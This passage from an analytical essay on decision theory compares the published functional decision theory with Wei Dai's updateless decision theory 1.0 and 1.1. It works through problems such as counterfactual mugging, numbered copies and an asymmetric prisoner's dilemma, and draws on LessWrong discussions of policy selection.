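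To get a single answer, dxu has to let the agent's choice determine whether she is real. This allows a fact about her present situation to vary with her decision, which Schwarz had already rejected. The reply also works only if the predictor's model of her has a point of view. A blackmailer who predicted her behaviour by reading about decision theory would not create a simulation that she might be. And if she cares only about her own fate, as one of MacAskill's commenters observes, she can reason that taking Left makes no difference if she is a simulation about to end and is disastrous if she is real, and so take Right.

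### Where the paper discloses the commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge adopting updatelessness. In their fifth section they present it, alongside subjunctive dependence, as a difference from CDT and promise to examine the consequences of both. In the sixth they write that Fiona does not condition, and they call the resulting line of reasoning remarkable. In the ninth, discussing the blackmail letter, they say that an agent should entertain the hypothesis that if her action were different, she might have seen different things.

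The omissions occur where *Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality* states the theory. The abstract defines FDT by the question of which output of the agent's decision function would yield the best outcome, then claims success in Parfit's hitchhiker, which does not follow from that question alone. The third section says that an FDT agent considers scenarios in which her function's output changes, along with everything that subjunctively depends on it, "but everything else is held fixed". Read literally, this lets the contents of a full box vary, because they depend on her output. It also holds fixed the result of a coin toss that she has already seen, so it conflicts with equation (4) on counterfactual mugging if "tails" counts as an observation.

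The fourth section of *Functional Decision Theory* argues for one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. It notes that FDT prescribes this "even when the agent knows for sure that box B is full!" but leaves the explanation for later. Readers therefore see the arguments from precommitment, information and utility before they learn that these arguments have to justify not conditioning on what the agent sees. The conclusion says that FDT's supporters still need a method for discovering subjunctive dependencies and a formal definition of fair dilemmas. It does not address which of her earlier probabilities an agent should go back to when she has already seen the result of a prediction.

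## How do versions 1.0 and 1.1 of updateless decision theory differ?

UDT 1.0 picks the best output for the input it has received. UDT 1.1 picks the best policy and then returns whatever that policy assigns to its input. Neither version conditions on the input, so both are updateless. However, only 1.1 meets Yudkowsky's 2016 definition, which is about agents who choose policies.

### Version 1.0

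Wei Dai described the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that he wrote because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish timeless decision theory soon. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published the post on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision program, S. S has access to its own source code and to an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y, which it chooses by working out what would happen if it returned Y on X instead of some other output Z. Any program that runs S on X would receive Y. A program would also be affected if it runs a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. (Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators are linked in the same way, since both depend on one sum.) Dai treats the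 physical universe as a program with S inside it, so S's choice of output influences how the universe runs.

S starts with a list of world programs that it cares about, because it may not know which of them is the actual universe. It also has a utility function over their histories, where a history is the full record of a program's run. When X arrives, S proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a possible output Y and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
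2. It works out how probable each combination of histories would be on that supposition.
3. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination and adds up the results.
4. It repeats this for every other output and returns the one with the highest total.

Step 2 relies on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates the results of computations S cannot carry out in full. Dai assumes that S has this subroutine and does not specify how it works.

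McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total for output Y as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

In this formula, E is a list of histories, one for each world program, not an expected value. The sum runs over all such lists. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X.

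The input X therefore determines which of its outputs S varies. It does not remove any histories from the sum, and histories in which S never receives X keep whatever probability they have on the supposition. However, this depends on how one reads M, because McAllister formally requires only that M is never negative and that its values sum to 1 for each X and Y. An M that gave probability zero to every history without X would meet both requirements, and a program that used it would be updateful.

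Dai says that S does not need to set any probabilities to zero and rescale the rest, as it would when conditioning. If a world program never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return on X, it adds the same amount to the total for every Y, so S can ignore it without changing the ranking.

He illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Suppose the first ball was red. A Bayesian would update and say 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. S does not update, so it still considers every order in which the ten balls could come out, including those that begin with white. But its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. The second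 ball is red in 4/9 of those, so the answer with the best average score is also 4/9.

In counterfactual mugging, the possibility that S has not observed does depend on its output. Dai models the problem as a world program in which the agent begins with $100. (His Omega asks for money on heads, but the sides are swapped here to match Nesov's version.) If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S pays. If it lands heads, the program never gives S that input, but it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "tails" and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay.

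S must therefore take the heads outcome into account. If Omega predicts perfectly, S pays, as does an agent who follows equation (4). Dai requires only that paying make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. With these sums, and utility equal to money, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough.

### When choosing one output at a time fails

Dai at first assumed that a program choosing the best output for each input would arrive at the best policy overall. In February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample. Omega tells you that it has copied you and has given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

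Given input 1, UDT 1.0 has to work out what returning A would imply about S's output on input 2. Dai considers two possibilities, and neither works.

Suppose first that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies then choose alike and get $0, whichever output they give.

Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, and S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both outputs seem to lead to $10, so S is indifferent and may as well return A. The other copy reasons the same way on input 2 and also returns A, so both get nothing instead of the $10 they expected.

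UDT 1.0 can succeed here. Suppose that on input 1 the mathematical intuition is that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, and on input 2 that copy 1 will return A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both collect $10. One commenter argued that such programs exist and count as UDT 1.0, while another called it cheating to build the right strategies into the mathematical intuition. The second view seems right as a criticism of the theory, because UDT 1.0 gives S no reason to hold these beliefs instead of the ones that fail. The opposite beliefs, which lead copy 1 to return B and copy 2 to return A, would work equally well, but a program that mixed the two sets would lose.

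*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example in which the trouble doesn't come from a tie. An agent chooses between a red and a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. It knows these payoffs throughout.

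Let r be the probability that the agent assigns to choosing red on the other occasion, and suppose it treats the two choices as independent. Red is then worth $5 × r and green $10 × (1 − r), so the agent presses red if r is above two thirds. An agent that expects to press red both times therefore does so and gets $5, and each choice is the best response to the other. If the experimenter did not tell the agent which occasion it was, the two choices would be responses to the same observation. UDT 1.0 would then set both at once and press green both times.

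The same thing can happen when the agent makes only one real choice. In an example from LessWrong's article *Updateless Decision Theory*, somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent using UDT 1.0 can settle for $10 if its prior favours the simulated agent choosing $10.

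### Version 1.1

Dai's remedy was to have the program put its input aside and choose a whole policy. It goes through every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement, works out the consequences of each for the world programs, and finds the best one. Only then does it look at its input and return the corresponding output. In McAllister's notation, the program scores each mapping f by

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

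M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the program implemented f. The program picks the mapping f* with the highest score and returns f*(X). X does not appear in the scoring formula, so here the notation alone ensures that the program does not condition on X.

With two inputs and two outputs, the copies have four mappings to compare:

| Mapping | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
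|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

The program ranks f₃ and f₄ equally, and both copies break the tie in the same way because they run the same code. If both pick f₃, copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10. Each would also get $10 if both picked f₄.

UDT 1.0 can also face a tie in this problem, and its copies also break it the same way, but the tie is between A and B, so both copies output the same letter. Under 1.1, the copies agree on a mapping that assigns them different letters. Each copy's number now determines its letter, whereas under 1.0 it only determined which of its own outputs the copy varied. In the button problem, UDT 1.1 compares four mappings, assigns green-green a value of $10, and chooses it regardless of what it might have expected itself to do.

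Dai claims that this works only where every agent has the same source code and the same preferences. If the copies had different programs, and copy 1 broke the tie in favour of f₃ while copy 2 broke it in favour of f₄, both would return A and get nothing. A commenter asked what would happen if Omega labelled the agents with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2, since two different programs might not put the suits in the same order. Dai concluded that if reasoning about logical correlations does not reliably coordinate an agent with its own copy, it may not be enough to produce outcomes that are good and fair to everyone when agents have different preferences.

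The 2009 discussion already included the idea of choosing a mapping. In the urn example, Dai suggests that S could approximate the right answers by generating random functions from histories to predictions and computing each one's average score, which is a search over policies. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* also proposes that S return the entry for X in the "giant lookup table" that its creator would have written with unlimited time.

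### Two independent features

Demski and colleagues write the two versions in a form that shows what they share:

UDT 1.0: π\*(o) = argmax over a of E_p(u | π\*(o) = a)

UDT 1.1: π\* = argmax over π of E_p(u | π\* = π)

Here o is the observation, π\* is the agent's policy, u is utility, and E_p is the expected value under the agent's prior, p. In describing 1.0, they trace the name "updateless" to this use of the prior. In the formula for 1.0, o occurs only inside the statement "my response to o is a". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise put the observation, x, only inside the name of FDT's decision node.

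An agent could also choose a whole policy after conditioning on what it has seen. This agent differs from UDT 1.0 because it succeeds in the numbered copies problem, where UDT 1.0 may fail, but may fail in counterfactual mugging, where UDT 1.0 succeeds.

Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging hears "tails", rules out heads, and then scores every policy with the revised probabilities. Any policy that pays on tails loses $100 and any policy that refuses on tails loses nothing, so the agent refuses, even though it has considered whole policies. UDT 1.0 considers only its response to tails, but it pays because it still includes heads in its expected utility calculation.

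In the numbered copies problem, an agent that learns it is copy 1 rules out nothing relevant, because the other copy exists and gets the number 2 in any case. If the agent then chooses among mappings, it finds the same tie between f₃ and f₄. Copy 2 finds the same tie and breaks it the same way, so both collect $10. UDT 1.0, which conditions on nothing, may still get $0.

| How the agent decides | Counterfactual mugging | Numbered copies |
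|---|---|---|
| Conditions, then selects an action | Refuses | Can get $0 |
| Conditions, then selects a policy | Refuses | Gets $10 |
| Does not condition, selects an action (UDT 1.0) | Pays | Can get $0 |
| Does not condition, selects a policy (UDT 1.1) | Pays | Gets $10 |

Counterfactual mugging tests whether an agent conditions on its observations, while the problem of the numbered copies tests whether it selects a policy. A theory on which the agent pays in counterfactual mugging may therefore resemble either version of UDT, and only a problem like that of the numbered copies can show which.

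The two versions agree when the total utility splits into separate parts that each depend on the response to just one input, as in the urn and umbrella cases. They also agree when only one response matters, as in counterfactual mugging. They can choose differently when the value of a response to one input depends on the agent's response to another. An agent in that position resembles several players who share the same payoffs but move separately. They can reach a point where no player would gain by changing only their own move, even though all of them might gain by changing their moves together.

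### What version 1.1 costs

With k possible outputs and n possible inputs, UDT 1.0 compares only k outputs, while UDT 1.1 compares kⁿ mappings from inputs to outputs. An agent that has made ten yes-or-no observations could have received any of 1,024 inputs. If it has two actions to choose from, UDT 1.0 compares two options and UDT 1.1 compares 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Each additional yes-or-no observation doubles the number of inputs and so squares the number of mappings. Dai's input X contains all the program's memories and sensory data, which is far more than ten bits.

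McAllister lets the designer limit the search to mappings that the program, given its information, might be implementing. An older copy of LessWrong's article, also titled *Updateless Decision Theory*, says UDT 1.1 allows that part of the agent's mapping may be fixed in advance and outside its control. Such a restriction shortens the list of mappings, but the program still needs information about which ones it can leave out.

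But a program that remembers f\* needs to calculate expected utilities only once. McAllister points out that the program doesn't use its input until the last step, when it applies f\* to X.

But if the program can find f\* before it receives any input, it cannot use a description of the problem that arrives as input. In Dai's story, the copies learn the rules of the game by hearing Omega explain them. If X includes everything the copies hear, f\* must cover every explanation that Omega might have given, and the program needs probabilities for all the corresponding worlds. The table of four mappings avoids this requirement by treating the rules as known and only the number as input.

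Commenters discussing the example settled on a similar division. They took the input to be whatever the agent has not yet received or processed, and treated the rest of its information as part of its source code, which may affect its probabilities. On that division, an agent that has already processed "tails" when it chooses a policy will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The same question therefore arises for UDT 1.1 as for equation (4) about what belongs in the prior and what counts as an observation. Dai's definition of X answers it by putting all memories and sensory data into the input, so the program must do a very large calculation using a prior that does not depend on experience.

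Demski and colleagues think it infeasible to build a powerful agent that chooses its response to every situation in one big computation, because a realistic agent has to do new thinking when a situation arises. They therefore prefer UDT 1.0, although 1.1 is easier to prove things about. To prove that a UDT 1.1 agent would not want to modify itself, they need only assume that the utility of a policy depends on its outward behaviour. Their simplest proof for UDT 1.0 also assumes that the agent never gets stuck in a policy like red-red, since an agent that could foresee this would have a reason to turn itself into a 1.1 agent.

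They regard this extra assumption as too strong and give another proof in which the 1.0 agent knows its own decision rule but not which actions the rule will select. That proof requires the agent to estimate accurately how good its later choices will be before it knows what they are. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

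### Supposing "a if o" without conditioning on o

UDT 1.0 chooses actions without updating, so an evidential version of it has to condition on a response to an observation o without conditioning on o itself. Scott Garrabrant looked for a way to do this.

Garrabrant's agent has probabilities over its observation, its action and its utility. In this model, "I do a if I see o" is not an event with its own probability. Garrabrant looks for the distribution closest to the original among those in which the agent is certain to do a if it sees o. He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared, so there is more than one way to define the closest distribution.

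Suppose an agent can make one of two observations, o₁ or o₂, and take one of two actions, a₁ or a₂, and it gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. It then supposes that it does a₁ if it sees o₁. One method rules out the combination of o₁ with a₂ and rescales the other three to one third each. The probability of o₁ drops from one half to one third merely because the agent has decided what to do if o₁ occurs.

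This can distort a choice. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that it would do a₁ on seeing o₁. The method lowers the probability of o₁ from 50% to about 47% if the agent supposes that it does a₁, and to about 9% if it supposes that it does a₂. An agent for whom o₁ is bad news would then have a reason to do a₂, the unexpected action, because that would make o₁ seem less likely to have occurred.

Garrabrant favours a method that moves the one-quarter probability from "o₁ with a₂" to "o₁ with a₁". The probability of o₁ stays at one half, and the probabilities for o₂ don't change. He points out that the agent then believes it can never change the probability of its own observation, which seems bad for problems like the transparent Newcomb problem.

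With this method, the part of the expected utility that varies with the action is the probability of o multiplied by the expected utility given o and a. The probability of o is the same for every action, so although the agent keeps its original probabilities, it ranks actions exactly as an ordinary EDT agent does after conditioning on o. It takes both boxes when it sees the million, and it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

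This happens because, when the coin lands heads, the model records that the agent saw heads and what it then did, but not what it would have done on tails, which is what Omega predicts. Garrabrant suggests treating the real agent and the one in Omega's head as separate instances and making the supposition about all of them at once. One instance's decision could then affect what another sees. He finds this unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

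Dai's S(X) and Demski and colleagues' π\*(o) avoid the difficulty in the same way as FDT's decision nodes, because the model includes the agent's response to each observation whether or not the observation occurs. An evidential agent can then condition on "my response to tails is to pay" without conditioning on tails. But the agent needs probabilities for its responses to inputs it may never receive, and it must be unsure of its response to the input it has received, just as any EDT agent must be unsure of its act.

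## Does published FDT match UDT 1.0 or UDT 1.1?

Equation (4), which selects an action, corresponds to UDT 1.0. The policy-selecting version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which they describe only in footnotes, corresponds to UDT 1.1. According to footnote 7, the difference matters in certain multi-agent dilemmas but not in the paper, though both parts of that claim need qualification.

### Equation (4) and UDT 1.0

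In both FDT's Equation (4) and Demski and colleagues' formula for UDT 1.0, the observation appears only in the label for what the agent varies. riceissa puts FDT and UDT 1.0 under one heading, thinks they give the same decisions, and asks to hear of any problem where they differ.

FDT and UDT differ in how the agent works out what would follow from an output. An FDT agent intervenes on a node in a graph, which cuts any arrows leading into that node. Dai left this step to the program's "mathematical intuition". In a comment under riceissa's post, he describes UDT as "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". The program treats its own output as a fact about its source code that it has not yet worked out, and conditions on that fact. Dai finds this simpler than using a graph and knows of no compelling argument for the graph. In footnote 9, Yudkowsky and Soares mention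 a version of FDT that works the same way. They set it aside because they have no definition of conditional probability that covers false logical sentences, such as "my function returns two-box" when it returns one-box.

Intervening and conditioning can give different results only if the decision node has causes in the graph, and it has none in the graphs that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for Fiona. But an agent might think that some deeper trait of hers determines how she responds to several observations. She would then learn something about her other responses by conditioning on one of them, but not by intervening on it. A problem of the kind riceissa asks for would have to use this difference, as a variant of the guard and inmate dilemma, discussed below, does.

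### The policy version as a formula

riceissa writes the footnotes' version of FDT like this, with π ranging over policies:

(FDT(P, x))(x) = (argmax over π of Σ P(OUTCOME = o | true(FDT(P, x) = π)) · U(o))(x)

The large bracket on the right is the policy with the highest expected utility. The final (x) applies that policy to what the agent has seen, which gives an action. The formula has no graph because it uses the "true" operator, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave undefined.

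In the comments, Gurkenglas asked whether the left side should be FDT(P, x). riceissa replied that FDT(P, x) here is a policy, so the agent still has to apply it to x. But riceissa then doubted whether x belongs inside the "true" operator at all. If the agent supposes only that FDT(P) = π, the policy is FDT(P) and her action is FDT(P)(x). Gurkenglas found a similar mismatch in a formula for UDT 1.1 by Daniel Hintze, which has an action on the left and a policy on the right. riceissa agreed, and guessed that the agent doesn't need her observation to suppose that she follows a given policy.

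That guess is right, and the policy version works only if x is dropped from the name of the node. In Dai's problem, two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2 and win if they choose different letters. If x stays in the name, copy 1 varies FDT(P, 1) and copy 2 varies FDT(P, 2). Copy 1 can set her node to the policy "A on 1, B on 2", but the "B on 2" part never takes effect because copy 2 gets her policy from the other node. Copy 1 is therefore choosing a single letter, as under UDT 1.0, and can fail in the same way. The policy can coordinate the copies only if both take it from the same node.

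Yudkowsky and Soares's node FDT(−) and McAllister's account of UDT 1.1 both leave the input out at this stage. In the paper's graph notation, the policy version would therefore be

π\* = argmax over π of E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π))

after which the agent does π\*(x). This has the same shape as UDT 1.1.

| Theory | What the agent varies | What she uses her observation for | How she works out the consequences |
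|---|---|---|---|
| Equation (4) | Her response to x | To find which node to vary | Intervention in a graph |
| UDT 1.0 | Her response to x | To find which output to vary | Mathematical intuition |
| FDT in the footnotes | Her whole policy | To look up her action afterwards | Intervention on FDT(−) |
| UDT 1.1 | Her whole policy | To look up her action afterwards | Mathematical intuition |

Some readers take the policy version to be the published theory. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between people at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one participant understands updatelessness as evaluating whole policies relative to a prior, and so has been "rounding FDT off to 'updateless CDT.'" This describes the footnotes fairly accurately, but equation (4) does not evaluate policies. Soares and Levinstein's description of FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory also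 fits the footnotes better than the equation, which lacks the feature Dai added in version 1.1.

### Do policies matter in the paper's own examples?

For the transparent Newcomb problem, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that they don't. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the four policies have these expected values:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
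| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

An agent who selects policies picks the top row. Fiona chooses one node at a time, but the table shows that her best output at each node is the same whatever she expects to output at the other, so she ends up in the top row too.

Parfit's hitchhiker works the same way. In the two problems that involve letters, what the agent would do without a letter doesn't affect her payoff, so only one choice in her policy matters.

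The gym example is less straightforward. If getting fit takes forty visits, always going is worth $960,000 more than always skipping. But suppose each visit has its own node because the agent's observations change between visits. If she expects to skip the other visits, going today costs her $1,000 and doesn't make her fit, so she skips today too. An agent who chose a policy would compare "always go" with "always skip" and go.

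If all the visits may share a single node, as Yudkowsky and Soares's verdict requires, then choosing policies instead of actions makes no difference and footnote 7 is right about this example too, but if equation (4) applies as printed, the footnote is wrong. The same difficulty arises with the ten voters, who each win only if all of them pay to vote, since no two voters have exactly the same observations.

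### The dispute over footnote 7

Vladimir Slepnev, whose comments on policy selection riceissa cites, objected to the footnote in a LessWrong thread about the 2017 paper. He called published FDT a downgrade from UDT because it leaves out the fix that Dai made in version 1.1, and he denied that the fix would matter only in multi-agent problems. Another participant pointed out that the paper doesn't endorse version 1.0, since both footnotes state a preference for policies.

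Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, relayed Soares's replies to the thread. In the first, Soares said that every case he knew of where an agent needs UDT 1.1 involves some kind of multi-agent coordination. He added that he and others used to credit policy selection for a lot that an agent in fact achieves by not updating on its observations.

He is right on this last point. Refusing blackmail, paying in counterfactual mugging and one-boxing with transparent boxes all follow from equation (4), which selects single actions. His remark also revises his 2015 account with Fallenstein, which named policy selection as an insight and did not list updatelessness separately. But it doesn't show that the remaining work always involves several agents, and participants in the thread offered examples meant to show otherwise.

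### The red room and the blue room

One of them argued that coordination, amnesia and prediction all call for version 1.1, and that they are really one set of problems. The example comes in three forms:

- Two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each presses button A or button B. If they press different buttons, both get $100.
- One person wakes up with amnesia on two consecutive days, in a red room on one day and a blue room on the other. If she presses different buttons on the two days, she gets $100.
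- One person wakes up once, in a red or a blue room. A predictor forecasts which button she would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and she gets $100 if it differs from the one she presses.

If the two people run the same decision procedure, the first form is Dai's problem of the numbered copies with colours in place of numbers. In the second, amnesia matters because a person who remembered yesterday's button could press the other one. The third involves only one person and one decision.

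Equation (4) treats all three alike. The agent has a "red" node and a "blue" node, and she wins if their outputs differ. Suppose she wakes in the red room and assigns probability b to pressing A in the blue room. Setting the "red" node to A has an expected value of $100 × (1 − b), and setting it to B has an expected value of $100 × b. She therefore presses whichever button she thinks she is less likely to press in the blue room. She reasons the same way about the red room if she wakes in the blue one.

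Whether she wins depends on what she expects herself to do in the other room. If she thinks B more likely in the red room and A more likely in the blue room, she presses B in red and A in blue, and gets $100. If she thinks A more likely in both rooms, she presses B in both and gets nothing. If she has no idea, she is indifferent between the buttons, and a rule such as "when in doubt, press A" also leaves her with nothing. A policy-selecting agent compares the four mappings from rooms to buttons, finds two that are worth $100, and follows the same one in both rooms.

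As with the numbered copies, conditioning on what she sees makes no difference, so Soares's point that much of the benefit comes from refusing to update doesn't help with this problem.

However, equation (4) fails here only when the agent is wrong or undecided about what she will do. For example, if she expects to press A in both rooms and then presses B in both, she was wrong both times. If she knows for certain what she will do in each room, and equation (4) prescribes those actions, her two responses differ and she wins. A defender of the equation could say that the trouble lies in her self-knowledge, not her decision rule.

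### A loss that accurate beliefs can sustain

Another example from the thread closes off that defence. You will learn the value of some logical fact O, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then take action 0 or action 1. O might be whether a distant digit of π is odd. A predictor doesn't know O but knows your source code. It forecasts p₀, the chance that you take action 1 if O is 0, and p₁, the chance that you take action 1 if O is 1. Your utility depends only on the forecasts:

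U = p₀ − 100(p₀ − p₁)²

You gain a little by taking action 1 when O is 0, and lose a great deal if you respond differently to the two values. If your responses are deterministic and the predictor reads them correctly, each of p₀ and p₁ is either 0 or 1:

| Action when O = 0 | Action when O = 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −99 |
| 0 | 1 | −100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy is to take action 1 in both cases. An agent who chooses whole policies finds it at once.

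Now suppose an agent follows equation (4) and expects to take action 0 whatever she learns. Switching to action 1 would lower her utility from 0 to −99 if she learns that O is 0, and from 0 to −100 if she learns that O is 1. She therefore takes action 0 in both cases and gets 0. She predicts her own actions correctly but still misses the better policy. She would take action 1 on learning that O is 0 only if she thought it at least 49.5% likely that she would also take it if O were 1. As in the rooms, updating on O changes nothing, because the value of O is not an input to her utility function.

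The example is somewhat weaker if the agent can randomize. Suppose she starts from action 0 in both cases, then takes action 1 with probability 0.005 when O is 0. Her utility rises to 0.005 − 100 × 0.005², or 0.0025. Her best response when O is 1 is then to match that probability, which raises her utility to 0.005. She can then add another 0.005 to the first probability, match it again, and so on. After 200 rounds she takes action 1 in both cases, the only point at which neither response can improve on its own. So an agent who can mix her actions freely, and who keeps adjusting until her expectations and choices agree, finds the best policy without comparing policies. But under equation (4) she picks one action from a finite list and makes no such adjustments. Even if she could mix, applying the equation once at each node while expecting action 0 in both cases would give her a utility of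 only 0.0025.

Soares accepted the example. He replied that he had not thought of putting such problems in terms of a predictor, and now agreed that it was wrong to say that policies matter only in multi-agent dilemmas. He kept the weaker claim that policy selection matters only in situations that one can transform into multi-agent problems, where a winning strategy requires the agents to coordinate "logically-before making their observations".

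Counterexamples to the weaker claim are hard to find, because in any problem with several possible observations one can treat the agent's responses as the moves of separate players who share a payoff. So the weaker claim amounts to little more than the claim that policies matter when the agent's responses need to be coordinated.

The original claim in footnote 7 is more informative, but its meaning depends on what counts as an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. If the twin counts as an agent, the single person in the room with a predictor is in a multi-agent dilemma, and the footnote holds. If it doesn't, the footnote is false, as Soares conceded.

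Whether an agent needs version 1.1 also depends on how she reasons about consequences. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter describes a game in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing. The commenter says UDT 1.0 can't solve this game. He has in mind a program that acts on what it can prove about its utility, and one player's response isn't enough to prove what the utility will be when the other player may have received a different instruction. But an agent who follows equation (4) obeys at both nodes, because obeying raises her expected winnings whatever she would do on the other instruction.

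### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* presents a case in which equation (4) supposedly leads FDT agents to a bad outcome that a policy would avoid. Somebody clones a deterministic agent and has her play a prisoner's dilemma against her clone. Chance makes one of them the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they can't communicate. The guard always scores one point more than the inmate would in the same position:

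| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The post argues that the two players have different observations and therefore different decision nodes, FDT(P, G, guard) and FDT(P, G, inmate). A function can return different outputs for the two roles without contradiction, so neither node is downstream of the other. When the guard varies her own node, the inmate's act stays unchanged, so she does better by defecting whether the inmate cooperates (6 against 4) or defects (0 against −4). The inmate also does better by defecting in both cases (5 against 3, and −1 against −5). Both defect and score 0 and −1, although they could have had 4 and 3 by cooperating. An agent who knew that she would face this game would want to bind herself to cooperate. According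 to the post, FDT therefore fails the test that Yudkowsky and Soares set for CDT, that a correct theory should endorse its own use.

The writer considers the reply that both outputs might depend on a deeper computation, C, so the two players' acts would still be correlated. This doesn't help, because the agent intervenes on her output, not on C, and the intervention cuts the arrow from C to her output.

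That last step is correct, but someone who compares 6 with 4 has already conditioned on being the guard, and equation (4) prescribes a different comparison. The writer assumes that FDT is updateless, but the summary at the top of the post says that "FDT updates, whereas UDT does not."

Suppose instead that the agent's role is her observation x, and that P gives each role a probability of one half. When she learns that she is the guard, she varies the "guard" node and averages over both roles. In the half of the cases where she is the guard, the node determines what she does. In the other half she is the inmate, the clone she faces is the guard, and the same node determines what the clone does. Averaging her score over the two roles gives:

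| Response as guard | Response as inmate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | ½ × 6 − ½ × 5 = 0.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −½ × 4 + ½ × 5 = 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | ½ × 0 − ½ × 1 = −0.5 |

If she would cooperate as the inmate, setting the "guard" node to "cooperate" is worth 3.5 and setting it to "defect" is worth 0.5. If she would defect as the inmate, the values are 0.5 and −0.5. The figures for the "inmate" node are the same, so she cooperates in either role, whatever she expects to do in the other, without comparing policies. Choosing one node at a time leads to the best policy here, as it does with the transparent boxes.

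The dilemma tests whether an agent updates on her role. If she puts her role into P, she defects even when selecting policies. An agent who is certain that she is the guard gives no weight to the cases in which she is the inmate. Her clone, who is certain of being the inmate, has a different P and therefore a different node in the policy version too, so the guard's policy can't influence the inmate's act.

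With other payoffs, the dilemma does distinguish an agent who chooses a policy from one who follows equation (4). If a player who cooperates against a defector scores four points less than before, −9 as the inmate and −8 as the guard, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma in each role. Cooperating in both roles still averages 3.5 and defecting in both still averages −0.5, but cooperating in only one role now averages −1.5. An agent who follows equation (4) defects if she is less than one-sixth confident that she would cooperate in the other role. If she reasons the same way in that role, she defects there too, as she expected. An agent who chooses a policy cooperates in both roles.

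Equation (4) and UDT 1.0 as Dai describes it can also give different answers in this variant. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that she is the kind who defects in both roles and a 10% chance that she is the kind who cooperates in both. Her graph has one node for her kind, with arrows to both decision nodes. Under equation (4), she intervenes on the "guard" node, which leaves the chance that she cooperates as the inmate at 10%. Cooperating is then worth 0.1 × 3.5 − 0.9 × 1.5, or −1, and defecting is worth −0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.5, or −0.6, so she defects. If she instead conditions on each action as the guard, she becomes certain that she would do the same as the inmate. Cooperating is then worth 3.5 and defecting −0.5, so she cooperates.

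After a commenter called Menotim pointed out footnote 7, the post's writer accepted that FDT solves the original dilemma if it returns a policy, and suggested intervening on a policy node upstream of every individual FDT decision, with every combination of decisions as a possible value. The writer admitted to not having read the paper carefully enough, but was disappointed that the paper's main formulation left out such an important distinction. An update at the top of the post now says that the result applies to the paper's formulation and not necessarily to the one that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. Even this claims too much, because an agent who follows equation (4) cooperates in the original dilemma if she treats her role as an observation.

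## What do later writings mean by functional decision theory?

In 2017, people at MIRI used "functional decision theory" (FDT) both for a particular theory with its own equation and for a family of theories built on one idea. Later writers use the term in one sense or the other, and only some of them treat FDT as updateless.

Many philosophers encountered the name "functional decision theory" in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. That paper does not contain equation (4). According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares drafted their longer paper first, and material cut from early drafts became *Cheating Death in Damascus*. MIRI announced the shorter paper in March 2017. Soares and Levinstein revised it after a workshop that May and published it in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020.

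### The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus*

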